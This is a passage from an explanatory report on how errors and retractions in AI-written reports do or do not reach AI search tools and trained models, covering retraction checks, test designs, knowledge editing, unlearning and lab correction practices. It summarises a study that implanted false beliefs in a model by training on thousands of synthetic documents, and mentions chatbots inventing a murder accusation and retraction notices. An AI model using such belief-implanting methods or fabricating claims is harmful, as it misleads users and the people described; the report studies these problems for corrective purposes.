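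The differences between the general chatbots are less informative because the test used only 15 articles. A score of eight out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 75%. A tool could also pass the overview questions by not finding the article. To check this, the team later used the tools to search for comparable sound articles. The tools found them in up to 90% of cases, but these were newer versions of the tools.

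The test also included the 2013 PREDIMED paper on the Mediterranean diet, which was retracted and replaced by a corrected version in 2018. A good overview should mention the trial but cite the corrected version. A tool that removed everything connected with a retraction would leave out sound evidence.

In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five. None of the answers noted a retraction.

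### Famous and obscure retractions

Tay's two tests help explain why some tools do flag retractions. In the first, Tay turned the title of a retracted paper into a question and put it to each tool. The paper, which *Nature Communications* published in 2020, claimed that informal mentorship affects junior scientists' later performance. Many people criticised it before and after its retraction.

Elicit, Ai2 ScholarQA and the "deep research" modes of general chatbots mentioned that the paper had been retracted. SciSpace, scite's assistant, Undermind and Primo Research Assistant summarised it without mentioning the retraction. Scopus AI left the paper out.

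For the second test, Tay chose a 2020 paper whose authors and journal had quietly retracted it in 2021, after a reader spotted errors in the analysis. Retraction Watch had published one post about it, and a comment on the review site PubPeer linked to that post, but no other journal article mentioned the retraction. Ai2 ScholarQA summarised the paper without warning that it had been retracted. Tay thinks the tool caught the retraction in the first test because other articles discussed it, which would mean it relied on the paper's critics rather than its official status.

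The deep research modes from OpenAI and Google still found the retraction because their searches of the open web happened to retrieve the Retraction Watch post that mentioned it. They did not check a database of retractions.

Tay found it hard to judge SciSpace, scite and Elicit in the second test because he struggled to get them to retrieve the paper at all. He suspects that some tools rank retracted papers lower. A paper with many citations could still rank high enough to appear, which would explain why the famous one was easy to find. If he is right, a tool may hide obscure retracted papers but still show the most influential ones.

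These tests used only two papers, so they can't show how often each tool succeeds, but they help explain the conflicting results elsewhere. A model without search can draw only on its training data. Asking a search tool directly about retractions can help if the notice is in the text it retrieved, as it did with NotebookLM, but not if the tool never retrieved the notice. Most people who ask for an overview of a subject won't know to ask about retractions.

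### Automatic checks

A program can check whether a paper has been retracted without relying on a language model to notice a warning. It looks up the paper's DOI in the Retraction Watch Database or a similar source, and removes or labels the paper if it has been retracted. The reference manager Zotero has done this with users' saved references since 2019, according to the library of Hamburg University of Technology (TUB, 2026). Clarivate, which owns the Web of Science index, shows reasons for retraction from the Retraction Watch data next to search results.

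Some AI tools have added similar checks. Christian Salem, a cofounder of Consensus, told MIT Technology Review that Consensus had not had good retraction data "until recently". The company began combining data from publishers, web searches and Retraction Watch, and in August 2025 its tool cited five of the 21 papers, down from 18. Elicit removes papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted. According to Tay, Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant also exclude retracted papers. Ai2 said at the time that its tool did not detect or remove retracted papers.

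The data on older journal articles are good enough to make this worthwhile. Of the 400 retracted papers sampled in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, OpenAlex listed 397 and marked 392 as retracted. But all of those retractions were at least two years old. A tool that updates its index only occasionally will miss recent retractions, and Tay told MIT Technology Review that most academic search engines do not check retraction data in real time.

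Removing retracted papers keeps users from learning about the retractions. Someone who asks about Wakefield's paper needs to be told that *The Lancet* retracted it. Tay recommends that research tools exclude retracted papers by default but offer a mode that shows them with a clear label. In that mode, an ordinary program should add the label to the citation, so that the label doesn't depend on the model. The tool should also give the model the retraction notice so that it can explain what went wrong.

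Labenbacher and colleagues suggest running the check after the model has written its answer. This catches papers that the model cited from memory as well as those it retrieved. It would also work on a finished AI-written report, and a program could look up 200 references in seconds.

Both checks cover only the papers that a report cites directly. The VITALITY study found 847 systematic reviews that had used retracted trials. A tool could exclude a retracted trial and still cite one of those reviews. Most of them have not been retracted, so a lookup would not flag them.

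### What current models do

Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so their exact rates probably don't apply to current tools. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, 44% of the findings had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. For example, a 2023 study found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake, but GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any when given the same prompts.

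There is little evidence on whether the handling of retractions has improved as much. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal described asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect how food tastes. It called one study "the most directly relevant" and did not mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. When they asked for a trustworthy article on how the molecule TIGIT regulates the immune response, ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper that its journal had retracted in 2024 for falsified data.

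Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, and McIntosh and Agrawal don't name the model version. The failures are still informative because the user had asked for trustworthy work and both retractions were public, one of them for nine years. Better models will probably overlook fewer warnings in the text they retrieve, and they may search more often without being told to, but they can't report a notice that is missing from every source they open.

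### Reports that no database lists

A withdrawn AI-written report is unlikely to appear in a retraction database, so finding no retraction there doesn't show that an AI-written report is sound. A tool should treat the report's status as unknown, but a simple filter would let it through.

The tool then has to find the notice in some other way. The withdrawal of OpenAI's three mathematics manuscripts would be fairly easy to find, because OpenAI put a notice on each one and Retraction Watch published an article about them two days after the release. A deep research tool could find that article, as it found the post about Tay's second paper. Several news organisations also covered the UHERO report's withdrawal. But if labs publish thousands of reports, journalists will not write about every withdrawal, and the lab's own notice may be the only one.

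Whether a tool finds that notice depends on where the lab puts it and which copy the tool reads. Search tools can still retrieve the old versions that OpenAI left available. If the notice is only in a change log, a tool that opens the manuscript directly or relies on a saved copy will miss it.

Corrections to single claims are even harder for these tools to notice, because a retraction database records one status for a whole document and can't record that claim 5 is wrong and the rest stands. OpenAI's 14 revised manuscripts were never retracted, so nothing would alert a tool that held the old text of one. Even if the tool found the correction, it would have to work out whether the passage it was going to use had changed.

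### A fair test on AI-written reports

Existing scoring methods would not detect this problem. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes one for systems that do scientific research:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

If a system cites no supporting sources, the denominator is 1. A report with 200 supporting citations, three of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.985. The score is easy to calculate from Retraction Watch and Crossref data, and it doesn't penalise a report for discussing a retraction openly. But a system could raise its score by adding unnecessary citations to unretracted papers, and a retracted paper counts the same whether it supports the main conclusion or a minor detail. Citing a withdrawn AI-written report would not lower the score if neither database lists it.

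A test on such reports would need its own list of errors. Labs could contribute 300 reports that they had just confirmed to contain a false claim, and 100 similar reports in which checkers had found none. The list should stay private until the test is over, so that nobody can adjust a tool to recognise it. Most of the reports should have had no press coverage, because famous cases would make the tools look better than they are.

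Before the lab publishes its notice, testers would ask each tool a question that depends on the false claim. This would take about a day and show whether the tool finds the report and repeats the error. Without this step, a tool that never retrieves the report would appear to have incorporated the correction.

Every lab would then publish a notice, with its form assigned at random. A third of the flawed reports would have the notice only in a change log. Another third would also have it at the top of the web page and on the first page of the file. The rest would have all of these, plus marks on the title and affected passages and the same facts in the metadata. Comparing the three groups would show how much a lab can achieve by placing its notices well, whatever the tool's makers do.

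The testers would ask again after a day, a week, a month and six months, each time in a new chat. In the bus report from earlier, where the fuel figure was wrong, they would put three questions to the tool:

- How much would the town save on each bus? The answer depends on the false claim, so the tool should give the corrected figure, add a warning or leave the claim out.
- How far does each bus travel in a year? That claim was sound, so a tool should still be able to use it.
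- Has the publisher corrected or withdrawn this report? This shows whether the tool can find the notice when somebody asks.

The question about distance matters because a tool could otherwise avoid every error by refusing to use AI-written reports. Similarly, a tool that attaches a warning to everything would fail on the 100 sound reports. Testers should also repeat each question several times, because in the study by Labenbacher and colleagues, asking again changed the rating of between 3% and 25% of a tool's answers.

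For every answer, the testers should record the model version, whether it searched, and the text it retrieved. They could then tell whether the tool used an old copy, opened the current report without reaching the notice, or retrieved the notice but didn't mention it. An old copy calls for more frequent updates, a missed notice calls for better placement, and an omitted notice calls for changes to the model or its instructions.

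With 100 reports in each group, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 40% to 60%. It would need more reports to compare tools that perform almost equally well.

Further questions could cover documents that repeat the false claim without citing the report. If a briefing paper has copied the saving of €30,000 per bus, a tool may retrieve the briefing paper and never open the corrected report. A notice on the original report would not help then, however well the lab had placed it. The tool would have to trace the number to its source, or find both figures and tell the user that they disagree.

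## Can a correction be put into a trained model?

A model that answers without searching the web relies on its weights, which stay the same until someone retrains or edits the model.

Nobody can delete a false claim from a model's weights the way they would delete a line from a document. During training, a program gives the model some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and slightly adjusts billions of weights to improve the prediction. After many repetitions, each fact depends on many weights, which also contribute to many other facts. This makes it hard to erase one piece of knowledge without damaging others, as *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) explains. The weights also don't record which documents a claim came from.

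### What models remember about retractions

Thelwall tested the three offline models on retractions they had a good chance of identifying. The 161 papers were famous, and journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked it to state whether the journal had retracted the paper, explain why, and copy out the notice. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B 19 (12%).

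Even when a model correctly identified a paper as retracted, any detailed reason it gave was usually wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a paper on superconductivity partly to fabricated data. But according to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing, and others had questioned its data on electrical resistance.

But all three models recognised the same 14 papers, when independent guesses would have produced less than one such match on average. They had apparently learned about a few of the retractions. The only reason given in many of the wrong answers was that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, so the models may have searched the abstract instead of using what they had learned in training.

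False alarms were rare. Thelwall ran the same check on 34,070 articles from eight journals, almost all of them in good standing. The models wrongly labeled an article as retracted 55 times when they had the full text and 28 times when they had only the title and abstract, though with the full text they gave no usable answer about half the time. Some false alarms included an invented retraction notice. The models couldn't determine a paper's status from its contents either. When Thelwall asked for "clear errors", all three reported them in most of the articles.

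A model can correctly reject a false claim even if it can't identify the paper behind it as retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* tested claims directly, using 59 questions about passages of EU law that the EU had officially corrected. Five models answered from memory. Of their 295 answers, 57% gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. Of the answers that gave one or the other, 45% gave the erroneous version. Only one answer was an admission of not knowing. An AI model made nearly all the judgements in the study, whose author co-founded a company that develops related tools.

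### Filtering the next model's training data

A developer can compare the training documents with a list of retracted papers and remove the matches before training the next model. The same study estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted by late 2022. In a sample of these papers, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection.

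However, filtering misses copies. The study also searched web pages used for training and found at least 124 errors in EU law that had been corrected but still appeared uncorrected on those pages. Of these, 113 were on sites other than the EU's own, so removing the official texts would have left them in place. A retracted finding can likewise survive in reviews and news articles.

It is also unclear whether filtering would change a model's answers much. The study compared a model trained on uncorrected EU law with the general model it was built from. Contrary to expectation, the legal model did not prefer the erroneous wording more often. Filtering also does not correct models already in use.

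### Further training on corrected documents

A developer can instead continue training an existing model on documents that contain the right information. The best evidence on this comes from experiments that did the reverse. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. For each fact, an AI system wrote thousands of textbook passages, news stories and other documents, all written as if the fact were true. The team then trained the model on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

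The model acted on the new facts as well as repeating them. When asked to program a smart oven, for example, it used the wrong temperature. It usually kept to an implanted fact when told to reason from first principles, and when another AI model argued against the fact over four turns. The method worked less well for facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. Putting a fact in the prompt also changed what the model did, but the model often abandoned it when challenged.

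A true correction should be at least as easy to teach as a false claim if it fits what the model already knows, though the experiment didn't test this. Varied documents worked better than rewordings of the same text, so republishing one correction notice many times may not be enough. For the bus report, a developer might write budgets, timetables and news stories that all use 40 litres per 100 km. At 40,000 documents per fact, 600 corrections would take 24 million documents, although fewer might be enough. The method also works for falsehoods, so if a developer trained a model on a mistaken correction, its answers could defend the mistake.

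Further training can also damage a model's other knowledge. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught four models false answers, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They then retested facts that the models had answered correctly before and that were connected to the changed facts through shared people, places or things. In about 139,000 pairs of a changed fact and a connected one, the answer about the connected fact became wrong about 36% of the time. Answers about frequently mentioned things were the most likely to change. Making the models preserve a small set of those answers during training reduced the damage. True corrections may do less damage than these falsehoods did, but developers should still retest connected facts after a correction.

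### Labelling a claim as false

A developer could also leave the false text in the training data and add a label. Labels work well when a model reads them in a prompt. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* tested five models by showing them the original and corrected passages side by side. Without labels, the models chose the correct version 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each passage had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

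Labels seem to work much less well in training. Slocum and colleagues repeated their experiment with a warning at the top of every document that the text was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A longer version of the warning pointed out which parts were false. The warnings reduced belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones, so training still raised the model's belief in those. Yet the model could easily identify the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

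Slocum and colleagues prevented this by training the model on conversations in which an instruction told it to pretend that the false facts were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the false facts. They suspect that it had learned to play a role.

A "RETRACTED" watermark that warns human readers may therefore fail to stop a model from learning the paper's findings. The evidence is indirect, because a retracted paper is a single document, not 40,000 documents repeating the same claim. The warnings also didn't give the model a correct answer to learn in place of the false one. A lab could test real notices by training three copies of a small model, each on a different version of the same papers: one with no notice, one with a notice on the first page, and one with the false sentences rewritten.

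### Editing a stored fact

Knowledge editing changes a small part of the weights directly, which takes far less computing than retraining. In the most common approach, a program finds the layer where changing the model's internal state at the subject's name most affects the answer. That layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers, *k*, by a table of weights, *W*. The program works out the output, *m*, that would lead the model to give the new answer, then looks for a change Δ that makes (*W* + Δ)*k* close to *m* while barely altering the outputs for unrelated subjects.

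Early papers reported high success rates for model editing, but tests since 2025 have been much less encouraging. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that edits meant to correct models' wrong answers worked 38.5% of the time on average when researchers asked the same questions in a realistic way. Success dropped sharply when they made many edits one after another.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that an edit may link a name to a word without capturing what the sentence means. In one of their examples, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model correctly completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it gives the same word when the sentence ends in "is not". The result is the same even when the model is edited with the statement that her language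 is *not* English. All nine methods they tested failed on negated sentences, and all did much worse when the model had to judge a statement true or false.

This is a particular problem for retractions, because they often provide no new answer. An editing method that replaces "French" with "English" has nothing to substitute for a theorem that is now merely unproved, like those in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts.

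### Facts that follow from the corrected one

A model can learn a correction and still get its consequences wrong. Suppose a developer teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model may correctly name Japan as her country, but name the leader of her old country when asked who leads the country she is a citizen of. Similarly, a model that has learned that a diesel bus burns 40 litres might still put the annual saving at €30,000.

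Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested three models with seven or eight billion weights. After ordinary further training on new facts, the models recalled them 97 to 100% of the time. But they answered only about 30% of the questions that required combining a new fact with one they already knew, compared with just over half when they already knew both facts.

The cause seems to be where training stores the new fact. To answer a two-step question, the model has to represent "her country" as Japan in its middle layers, where the second step begins. Ordinary training mostly changes the later layers, which determine the output word. When Shi replaced the internal state for "her country" with the one the model has when it reads about Japan, the model regained most of the lost ability.

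Shi then added this as a training goal, so that the phrase "the country of citizenship of" followed by the woman's name would produce nearly the same internal state as "Japan". The models then answered 62 to 71% of the two-step questions correctly, more than they managed with their own knowledge. But they still lost other knowledge, keeping only 46 to 66% of their previously correct answers on facts of the same kind about other people or things. Ordinary training did worse, keeping 26 to 42%.

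Shi's models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. A model that first writes "she is a citizen of Japan" can use that sentence for the second step, so the problem may be smaller for models that reason before answering.

Another option is to change the linked facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) did this, and its method scored 9.4% higher than the next best on questions with two to four steps. The editor has to know which facts to change, which is easier if the publisher has recorded how its claims depend on each other.

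### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove a claim without replacing it. A typical method trains the model to give a lower probability to answers that contain the claim and a higher probability to answers it should keep. A setting controls the balance between the two.

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried to make a model forget 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote two differently worded sets of questions about the claims, trained the model to forget the answers to one set, and tested it on both. If the model had forgotten the claims themselves, its scores on both sets should have fallen. The table shows two of the runs that trained on the first set, along with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

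| | Correct on first set | Correct on second set | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, before | 88% | 85% | 59% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after | 45% | 78% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 85% | 76% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 33% | 13% | 51% |

OLMo mostly lost the answers it had trained on but could still answer the reworded questions. Llama, with a different method, forgot both sets but also lost general knowledge. The results varied, and when OLMo trained on the second set, its score on the first fell to 55%. Across all their tests, including claims from papers still in good standing, Paul and colleagues found that forgetting was mostly limited to the wording used in training.

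Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that existing tests often miss both kinds of failure. A claim can come back when someone asks about it indirectly, and unrelated knowledge can disappear without any test question revealing it.

A model may also reconstruct a forgotten fact from related ones. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes finding the chains of reasoning that lead to the fact and removing enough supporting knowledge to break them all. That makes sense for secrets, but it could do harm when the aim is to correct an error. In the bus report, the wrong annual fuel cost follows from the fuel use, the distance and the diesel price. Removing the distance would break the chain, but the model would lose a correct figure.

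Even if a model perfectly unlearned a retracted paper, it couldn't warn users about the retraction. It might also find a copy on the web without a retraction notice and use the paper's claims again.

### Withdrawing a claim during a conversation

A user or a search tool can put the correction in the model's prompt instead of changing the weights. The model then has to work out what the correction affects, and it may discard too much.

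Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion weights. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The models always chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the statement that gave one candidate priority. The models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same because that candidate also had the highest score.

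The models seemed to abandon a conclusion when one of the reasons for it was withdrawn. In the bus report, they might have dropped the claim that switching saves money, even though another town's accounts still supported it. When the models could reason briefly before answering, the 46.7% rose to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped much less. Training them on such cases helped a lot on the same kind of task, but only modestly on others. A correction notice that lists the conclusions that still stand would spare the model some of this reasoning.

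### When a model takes back its own answer

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it has the information to get it right. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether models correct such answers without prompting. For example, they asked for a politician born in New York City and collected wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton. They kept an answer only if the model's replies to separate questions, such as where Clinton was born, showed that it had the right information. Then they let the model continue writing after its wrong answer.

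The three models, each with seven or eight billion weights, rarely retracted their wrong answers. The highest rate was 26%, for Llama 3.1 8B on questions of this kind. On questions about the children of little-known parents, the rate was between 1.5% and 15%.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier to read from a model's internal state whether it was treating an answer as true. The classifier was poor at identifying correct answers but good at predicting which answers the model would take back. Models apparently treated many of their wrong answers as true while writing them, even though they gave the correct information when asked separately.

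Pushing this internal state towards "false" made the models take back more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones, while pushing it towards "true" made them take back almost none. A model in the "false" state was more likely to keep writing after the answer and add details such as a birthplace, which gave it a chance to detect the mistake.

Training Llama on examples of right and wrong answers raised the share of errors it retracted from 26% to 85% on the first kind of question and from 15% to 90% on the second. But on the first kind, the share of its retractions that concerned correct answers also rose, from 10% to about 22%. Yang and Jia didn't study reasoning models, which often stop to correct themselves. The ability to retract errors also helps only if the right information is somewhere in the model. A model that has learned a false claim from a flawed report, and nothing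 that contradicts it, has no basis for retracting the claim.

### The right to have personal data corrected

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors about themselves corrected. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints that seek to apply these rules to ChatGPT.

The first complaint, from April 2024, concerns a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the data because correction was not possible. The Austrian regulator decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo,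 LLC*, still listed it as pending in December 2025.

In March 2025, noyb (2025) complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The answer mixed the invented crime with true details, including his home town. OpenAI has since updated its model to correct the falsehood, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. But noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and train the model further to remove inaccurate results. The Irish regulator now leads the case, which was still pending in early 2026.

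A decision could settle whether a developer must change the weights or need only stop the model from repeating the falsehood. Either way, the right covers only personal data, so it could help someone whom an AI-written report had wrongly accused of a crime but not a town that had relied on the wrong fuel figure.

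## What labs and users can do when an error is found

Nobody can yet reliably remove a false claim from a trained model, so a lab that finds an error in a report has to correct the documents and databases it can reach and notify the people it can contact. Checking before release makes errors rarer, correcting single claims fixes most of the rest, and withdrawal is for reports whose main conclusions no longer hold.

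A lab has to do much of the preparation before anyone finds an error. It can't put a notice on an old version it has overwritten, or write to users whose addresses it never asked for.

### A person who answers for the report

Every report should name a person who can correct or withdraw it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026) sets out a strict version of this rule, under which responsibility for correct arguments and accurate citations "remains exclusively with the human authors", whatever tools they used. Jim Portegies convened the 16 researchers who wrote it, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The group wants joint projects between mathematicians and AI companies to meet at least the same standards.

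The rule is hard to apply to a proof that a model wrote by itself. When OpenAI released its ten results in August, it argued that claiming human authorship of such a proof would misrepresent how the proof was produced. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. That is useful, but a reader who finds a broken lemma also needs to know whom to contact and who will decide how to respond. A lab could credit the model with the argument and still name an employee who is responsible for corrections.

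Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, suggests that large collaborations list who did the analysis, validation and writing, as laboratory sciences do. If the roles aren't distinct, every author should understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if there is a formal proof or an AI has checked the work.

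So far, only examples support naming someone on a report. Roberts had his name on the UHERO report, and he audited and withdrew it within eight days, but one case can't show that naming someone speeds up corrections.

### What mathematicians asked AI labs to do

The most detailed requests to AI labs come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI, OpenAI approached some of them about setting up an external advisory board, and they formed an independent group instead. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

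A week before OpenAI's October release, the group published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants that person to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands the result yet, the lab that produced it should do more:

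- Deposit the paper in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls. The repository should give each paper a permanent identifier, record later changes and preferably allow comments.
- Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
- Formalise the proof as far as possible. If that would take too long, state clearly which parts have a formal proof.
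- Explain how it chose the problems, and how many others of similar difficulty the models failed to solve.
- Search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, and rewrite the proof in the normal style of a mathematics paper.
- Help pay for the work of understanding the results, while existing nonprofit institutions decide who gets the money.

Several of the group's suggestions would make errors easier to handle. A permanent identifier lets a later author cite the exact paper, and a comment section lets readers report mistakes. If a lab records which model wrote each paper and finds that one model keeps making the same sign error, it knows which other papers to check. With machine-readable data linking each written statement to its formal version, readers could see whether an error in the text affects a theorem that Lean has checked.

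OpenAI followed part of this advice. It published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, many Lean proofs, an estimate of the computing used and statistics on the problems attempted. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences. But it put the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository while it looked for a community-hosted alternative. The owner of a repository can delete it or rewrite its history, so a lab that keeps the only record of its errors in its own repository can remove that record.

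In its first recommendation, AGMAI had asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. In its *Statements* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics, which urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, accused the company of ignoring this request. Constantin reported in *OpenAI maths release* (2026) that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

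The advisory group does not want checking to delay publication indefinitely. In late October it pressed OpenAI to publish another result, which the company had been holding back until the Lean proof was finished. OpenAI had by then reported that the proof was complete, so the group saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further" (quoted by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer, 2026).

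### How preprint servers handle withdrawals

Preprint servers also publish work that no journal has reviewed, so their rules are a useful model for labs. Withdrawal is fairly common there. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers, along with the comments explaining why they were withdrawn.

Most servers distinguish between revising a preprint and withdrawing it. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), which also covers its medical counterpart medRxiv, advises authors to post a revised version if they only want to correct something. It advises withdrawal if a preprint has flaws that other researchers need to know about before they use or cite it, for example because the authors no longer stand by its conclusions. The server can also withdraw a preprint if the author's institution reports fraud.

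Springer Nature's help page *Can I withdraw or remove my preprint from the platform?* similarly limits withdrawal to problems that a revised version can't solve, including errors that the authors can't or won't correct. The platform adds the withdrawal notice as a new version, keeps the DOI working and directs readers to the notice.

Servers differ more in what they tell readers. The medical publisher JMIR puts the explanation for a withdrawal on the first page of the PDF, followed by the original text, and refuses vague reasons such as a plan to do more experiments. OSF, a platform for sharing research, removes the content and keeps only basic details such as the title and authors, according to its help page *Withdrawing a Preprint*. OSF gives a reason only if the author provides one. Labs should follow JMIR's approach, because someone who had used one figure from a preprint could find out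 from JMIR's notice whether the figure was wrong, but might learn nothing from OSF's.

arXiv has a sensible rule for small changes. Under *To replace an article*, authors can fix trivial mistakes without creating a new version until arXiv announces the paper. After that, earlier versions stay public. A lab could likewise edit a report freely until release and number every change from then on.

Readers can ask medRxiv to alert them when someone updates or withdraws a particular preprint. Labs could offer the same service so that they don't have to search for people who want to hear about errors, though it would miss anyone who doesn't sign up.

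Withdrawals also need to reach other databases. INSPIRE HEP, an index of particle physics papers, instructs its staff to click a "Withdrawn" switch and delete the abstract and references by hand. This works for occasional withdrawals, but a lab with hundreds of corrections should publish each paper's status in a form that databases can copy automatically.

### From a reader's report to a notice

Readers need a public page where they can report an error and see what others have reported. Outsiders found the outdated solar price in the UHERO report and the invented references in Deloitte's. The lab should answer each complaint within a fixed time. It should leave rejected complaints visible, with its reasons, because reviewers make mistakes too and other readers may otherwise submit the same complaint.

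Once someone has reported a plausible error, the lab can proceed in this order:

1. If the error could affect a decision, put a notice at the top of the report the same day, stating which claim is under review.
2. Check the claim against its source, find the claims that depend on it, and search other reports for the same mistake.
3. Ask someone who did not produce the report to judge whether its main conclusions still hold.
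4. Publish the correction or withdrawal at its own permanent address, and link to it from a notice at the top of the old version.
5. Update the dated change log and the status that software reads.
6. Write to known users with the corrected claim and an explanation of what it changes.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Machine-readable status has some of the best support, but from only one tool, Consensus, which cited far fewer retracted papers once it had better retraction data. The flags on Wikipedia give some support for notices on the document. The only support for independent judgement in step 3 comes from the UHERO, Deloitte and "MAHA" cases, in which publishers or authors judged their own errors.

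Plain email alerts did poorly in both trials, so step 6 adds the corrected claim and its effects. This improvement is still untested. A change log probably reaches few readers by itself, but it takes almost no effort and prevents silent replacement.

### What labs can learn from security advisories

Software developers have already automated much of the work of notifying people affected by an error. A modern program may contain hundreds of components written by other people, and a security flaw in one of them can affect thousands of programs. The component's maintainer publishes an advisory with an identifying number, the affected versions and the first fixed version. Developers usually keep a file listing the exact version of every component they use. The maintainer doesn't need to know who uses the component, because a tool such as GitHub's Dependabot compares each developer's file with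 the advisories, alerts the developer to any match and can propose an update to a fixed version.

Naming the version is especially useful when a repair fails. In December 2021, developers discovered that Log4j, a widely used Java component for keeping logs, had a flaw that let attackers run code on other people's servers. Version 2.15.0 fixed it only partly, and version 2.16.0 followed within days. Anyone who had recorded their version could tell whether they were still vulnerable. A report needs the same kind of numbering when its first correction is also wrong, as Roberts's was.

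A lab could publish a similar entry for a report: "Bus report, versions 1.0 and 1.1, claim 57: charging takes four hours, not two. Fixed in version 1.2. Claims 58 to 61 also change." If a later document cited "version 1.1, claim 60", a program could match the citation to the entry and alert the document's author.

The comparison with software fails when people copy without citing. Tools that compare lists of components can miss code that a developer has pasted in, but this is an exception, because developers normally let a program install components from the list. A briefing paper, however, reads just as well if its author copied a number from an online report and left out the source.

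A document is also harder to repair than a program. A developer can often install the fixed component in minutes and run tests to see whether the program still works. Someone who has built an argument on a wrong number has to rethink the argument, and no test will show whether the new version is right.

Even in software, an alert doesn't always lead to a repair. In 2017, attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax through a flaw that had been public, with a fix available, for about two months. Equifax held the personal data of more than 100 million people, so it had a strong reason to act. Someone who wrote an old policy paper has much less to lose by ignoring a correction.

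Software developers often prepare a fix before they announce a security flaw, because attackers could learn of it from the announcement. A factual error in a report rarely creates that danger, so a lab should post a notice without waiting for the corrected version.

Advisories also cause false alarms, because a program may contain a flawed component without using the flawed part. Software suppliers can respond with a machine-readable statement that their product is affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. Authors could do the same for their papers. A review that cites the bus report only for its list of routes could carry the status "not affected", so its readers wouldn't have to check.

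### Three errors in one report

Suppose a lab has published version 1.0 of a report advising a town on electric buses. The report makes 200 claims, and the town council will vote on the recommendations next week. If someone finds an error, the right response depends on how much it affects the report.

| Error | Claims affected | What the lab should do | Whom it should contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link no longer opens, but an archive has the page | 0 | Edit the link and log the change | Nobody |
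| Charging takes four hours, not two | 5 | Correct the claims, with a notice | The council and other known users |
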